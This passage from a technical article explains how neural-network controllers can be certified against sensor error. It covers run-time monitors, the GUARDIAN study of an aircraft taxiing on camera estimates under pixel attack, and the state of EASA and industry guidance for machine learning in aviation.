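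However, the monitor can check only the measurement. If each measured variable can be wrong by up to 0.05, the monitor should accept only values up to 0.60 to guarantee that the true state lies in the 0.65 box. The sensor error also affects the command. In the scalar loop, a measurement error e changes the next state to x/2 − e, so a constant error of −0.6 drives the state towards 1.2, outside the certified interval. The certificate therefore has to include the sensor error as a disturbance, even with a monitor.

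If the certified set is invariant and the system starts inside it, the monitor should never raise an alarm. Any alarm means that some premise is false, perhaps because the load is heavier than modeled or a sensor has drifted. Comparing each measured state with the plant equation's prediction can often reveal the problem earlier. A difference larger than the assumed disturbance shows that the model or the sensor is wrong, even while the state is inside the set.

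The backup controller needs a guarantee of its own, and it must take over before recovery becomes impossible.

### When the sensor is a camera

Position and velocity sensors often have errors with a known maximum, which a box can describe. A camera does not measure the state directly, so a second network has to estimate it from the image. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) simulated an aircraft taxiing on a runway with such an estimator, which received images of only 8 by 16 pixels. A simple controller used the estimates to steer along the centreline. Without an attack, the aircraft stayed on the runway from most starting states. Changing each pixel value by at most 0.021, in a pattern chosen to mislead the estimator, was enough to steer the aircraft off the runway.

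A box around an image can represent this kind of attack, but it is a poor description of what a camera sees. It contains many images that no runway could produce, and it excludes images with a shadow or a wet patch, which may change some pixels by much more than 0.021. Certifying the whole loop would require a set that contains every image the camera can return from each state, in all weather and light, and nobody knows how to write such a set as a few quadratic inequalities.

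Rober and colleagues therefore move part of the verification to run time with a method called GUARDIAN. At each step, it uses bound propagation to find the range of states that the estimator could have returned for any image within the permitted pixel changes. It widens this range by the estimator's assumed error, then checks whether the proposed steering command is safe for every state in the range. If it is not, GUARDIAN replaces the command. In the simulation, the aircraft stayed on the runway under attack. The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, within the 0.1 seconds between commands.

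The guarantee still depends on a maximum pixel change and a maximum estimator error, both fixed in advance. The error bound comes from calibration after training, and calibration in clear weather would not establish the bound for fog. The method computes its safe set beforehand on a grid of states, which becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows. The method is most useful when the engineer can justify the error bound but cannot predict the individual images.

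### Which loops fit

The best candidates for a semidefinite certificate are small networks with fixed weights that control a plant with a few state variables. The plant should be close to linear over the certified range, with a measured bound on its deviation from the linear model. The sensors should measure the state directly, with errors of known size, and the limits should be linear. Motor drives, positioning stages and simple power converters often meet these conditions. A network that replaces model predictive control (MPC) in such a system is an especially good fit, because the MPC problem already contains a plant model and a list of limits.

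Each departure from this pattern makes the proof harder. A walking robot's equations change whenever a foot touches the ground. A nonlinear limit, like the one on the docking spacecraft's speed, has to be approximated. A requirement to visit two places repeatedly has to be stated in a language for behaviour over time, because it isn't a limit on the state. If a network keeps learning in operation, every update invalidates its certificate.

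These certificates are least suited to robots that act on camera images and open-ended instructions. Manganaris and colleagues argue that the growing complexity of learned controllers has made such robots practical, but also limits how confident anyone can be in the controllers. It may still be possible to certify a small part of the system, such as a network that turns a desired joint angle into a motor torque. That certificate would show that the torque stays within its limits, but not that the robot was right to move the joint.

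### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation authorities have worked out in some detail what evidence they want for learned components. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which sets objectives for developers and suggests ways to meet them. EASA considers formal methods, which include all the proofs discussed here, promising for showing robustness in adverse conditions but so far limited to local evaluations. It also expects developers to need specific verification methods, such as formal methods, to show that a network keeps its required properties when they convert it for the target computer.

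The paper does not mention semidefinite certificates in these objectives, but they could contribute to several of them:

| EASA objective | Possible contribution of a certificate |
|---|---|
| Verify the trained network's stability over its whole operating domain | Output bounds for a set of boxes that together cover the domain |
| Verify robustness in adverse conditions | Output bounds that allow for a stated sensor error |
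| Show that conversion has not harmed the network's properties | A new certificate for the converted weights |
| Assess differences between the training and target computers | A rounding-error bound that covers both |

EASA calls a network "stable" here if small changes in its input, such as sensor noise, do not change its output too much. This is different from closed-loop stability. The restriction to local evaluations matters less for a small controller than for an image classifier. A few hundred boxes may cover the whole domain of a controller with two state variables, but no practical number covers all possible images.

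Small controllers also have a hardware advantage because they can run on ordinary processors, which existing guidance largely covers. EASA says graphics processors will need specific guidance, partly because the timing of their operations can vary. The agency does not currently accept applications that learn in operation. It also asks for evidence about the training data and the network's performance on unseen data, and a certificate cannot replace that evidence.

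Practical experience with formal methods in this setting is still limited. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, completed with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace in 2023, applied them to a network that estimates the remaining life of bearings. The project found the methods useful for checking stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but concluded that the tools need to scale better. The network's estimates supported maintenance on the ground, so the project did not test a control loop.

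In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) also expects evidence to apply within a declared operational domain and operators to monitor the system after deployment. A certified input set with a run-time monitor fits both expectations well. EASA also suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. A semidefinite solver is not an AI tool, but the same principle would favour certificates, since a short, separate program can check them without relying on the solver.

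The binding rules are unfinished: EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act, but has not finalized them. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is meant to adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train network controllers, so the extension could matter for closed loops.

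The main industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are jointly preparing guidelines (ARP6983 and ED-324) for equipment that uses machine learning. In August 2025, they planned to publish them in June 2026 (SAE International & EUROCAE, 2025). The document is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning requires is due in June 2027.

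For now, a developer has objectives to meet but no list of approved methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools for concepts such as the operational domain. A developer relying on a semidefinite certificate would therefore have to persuade the authority that the method is suitable, and justify the plant model, input set and sensor bounds as well as the proof.
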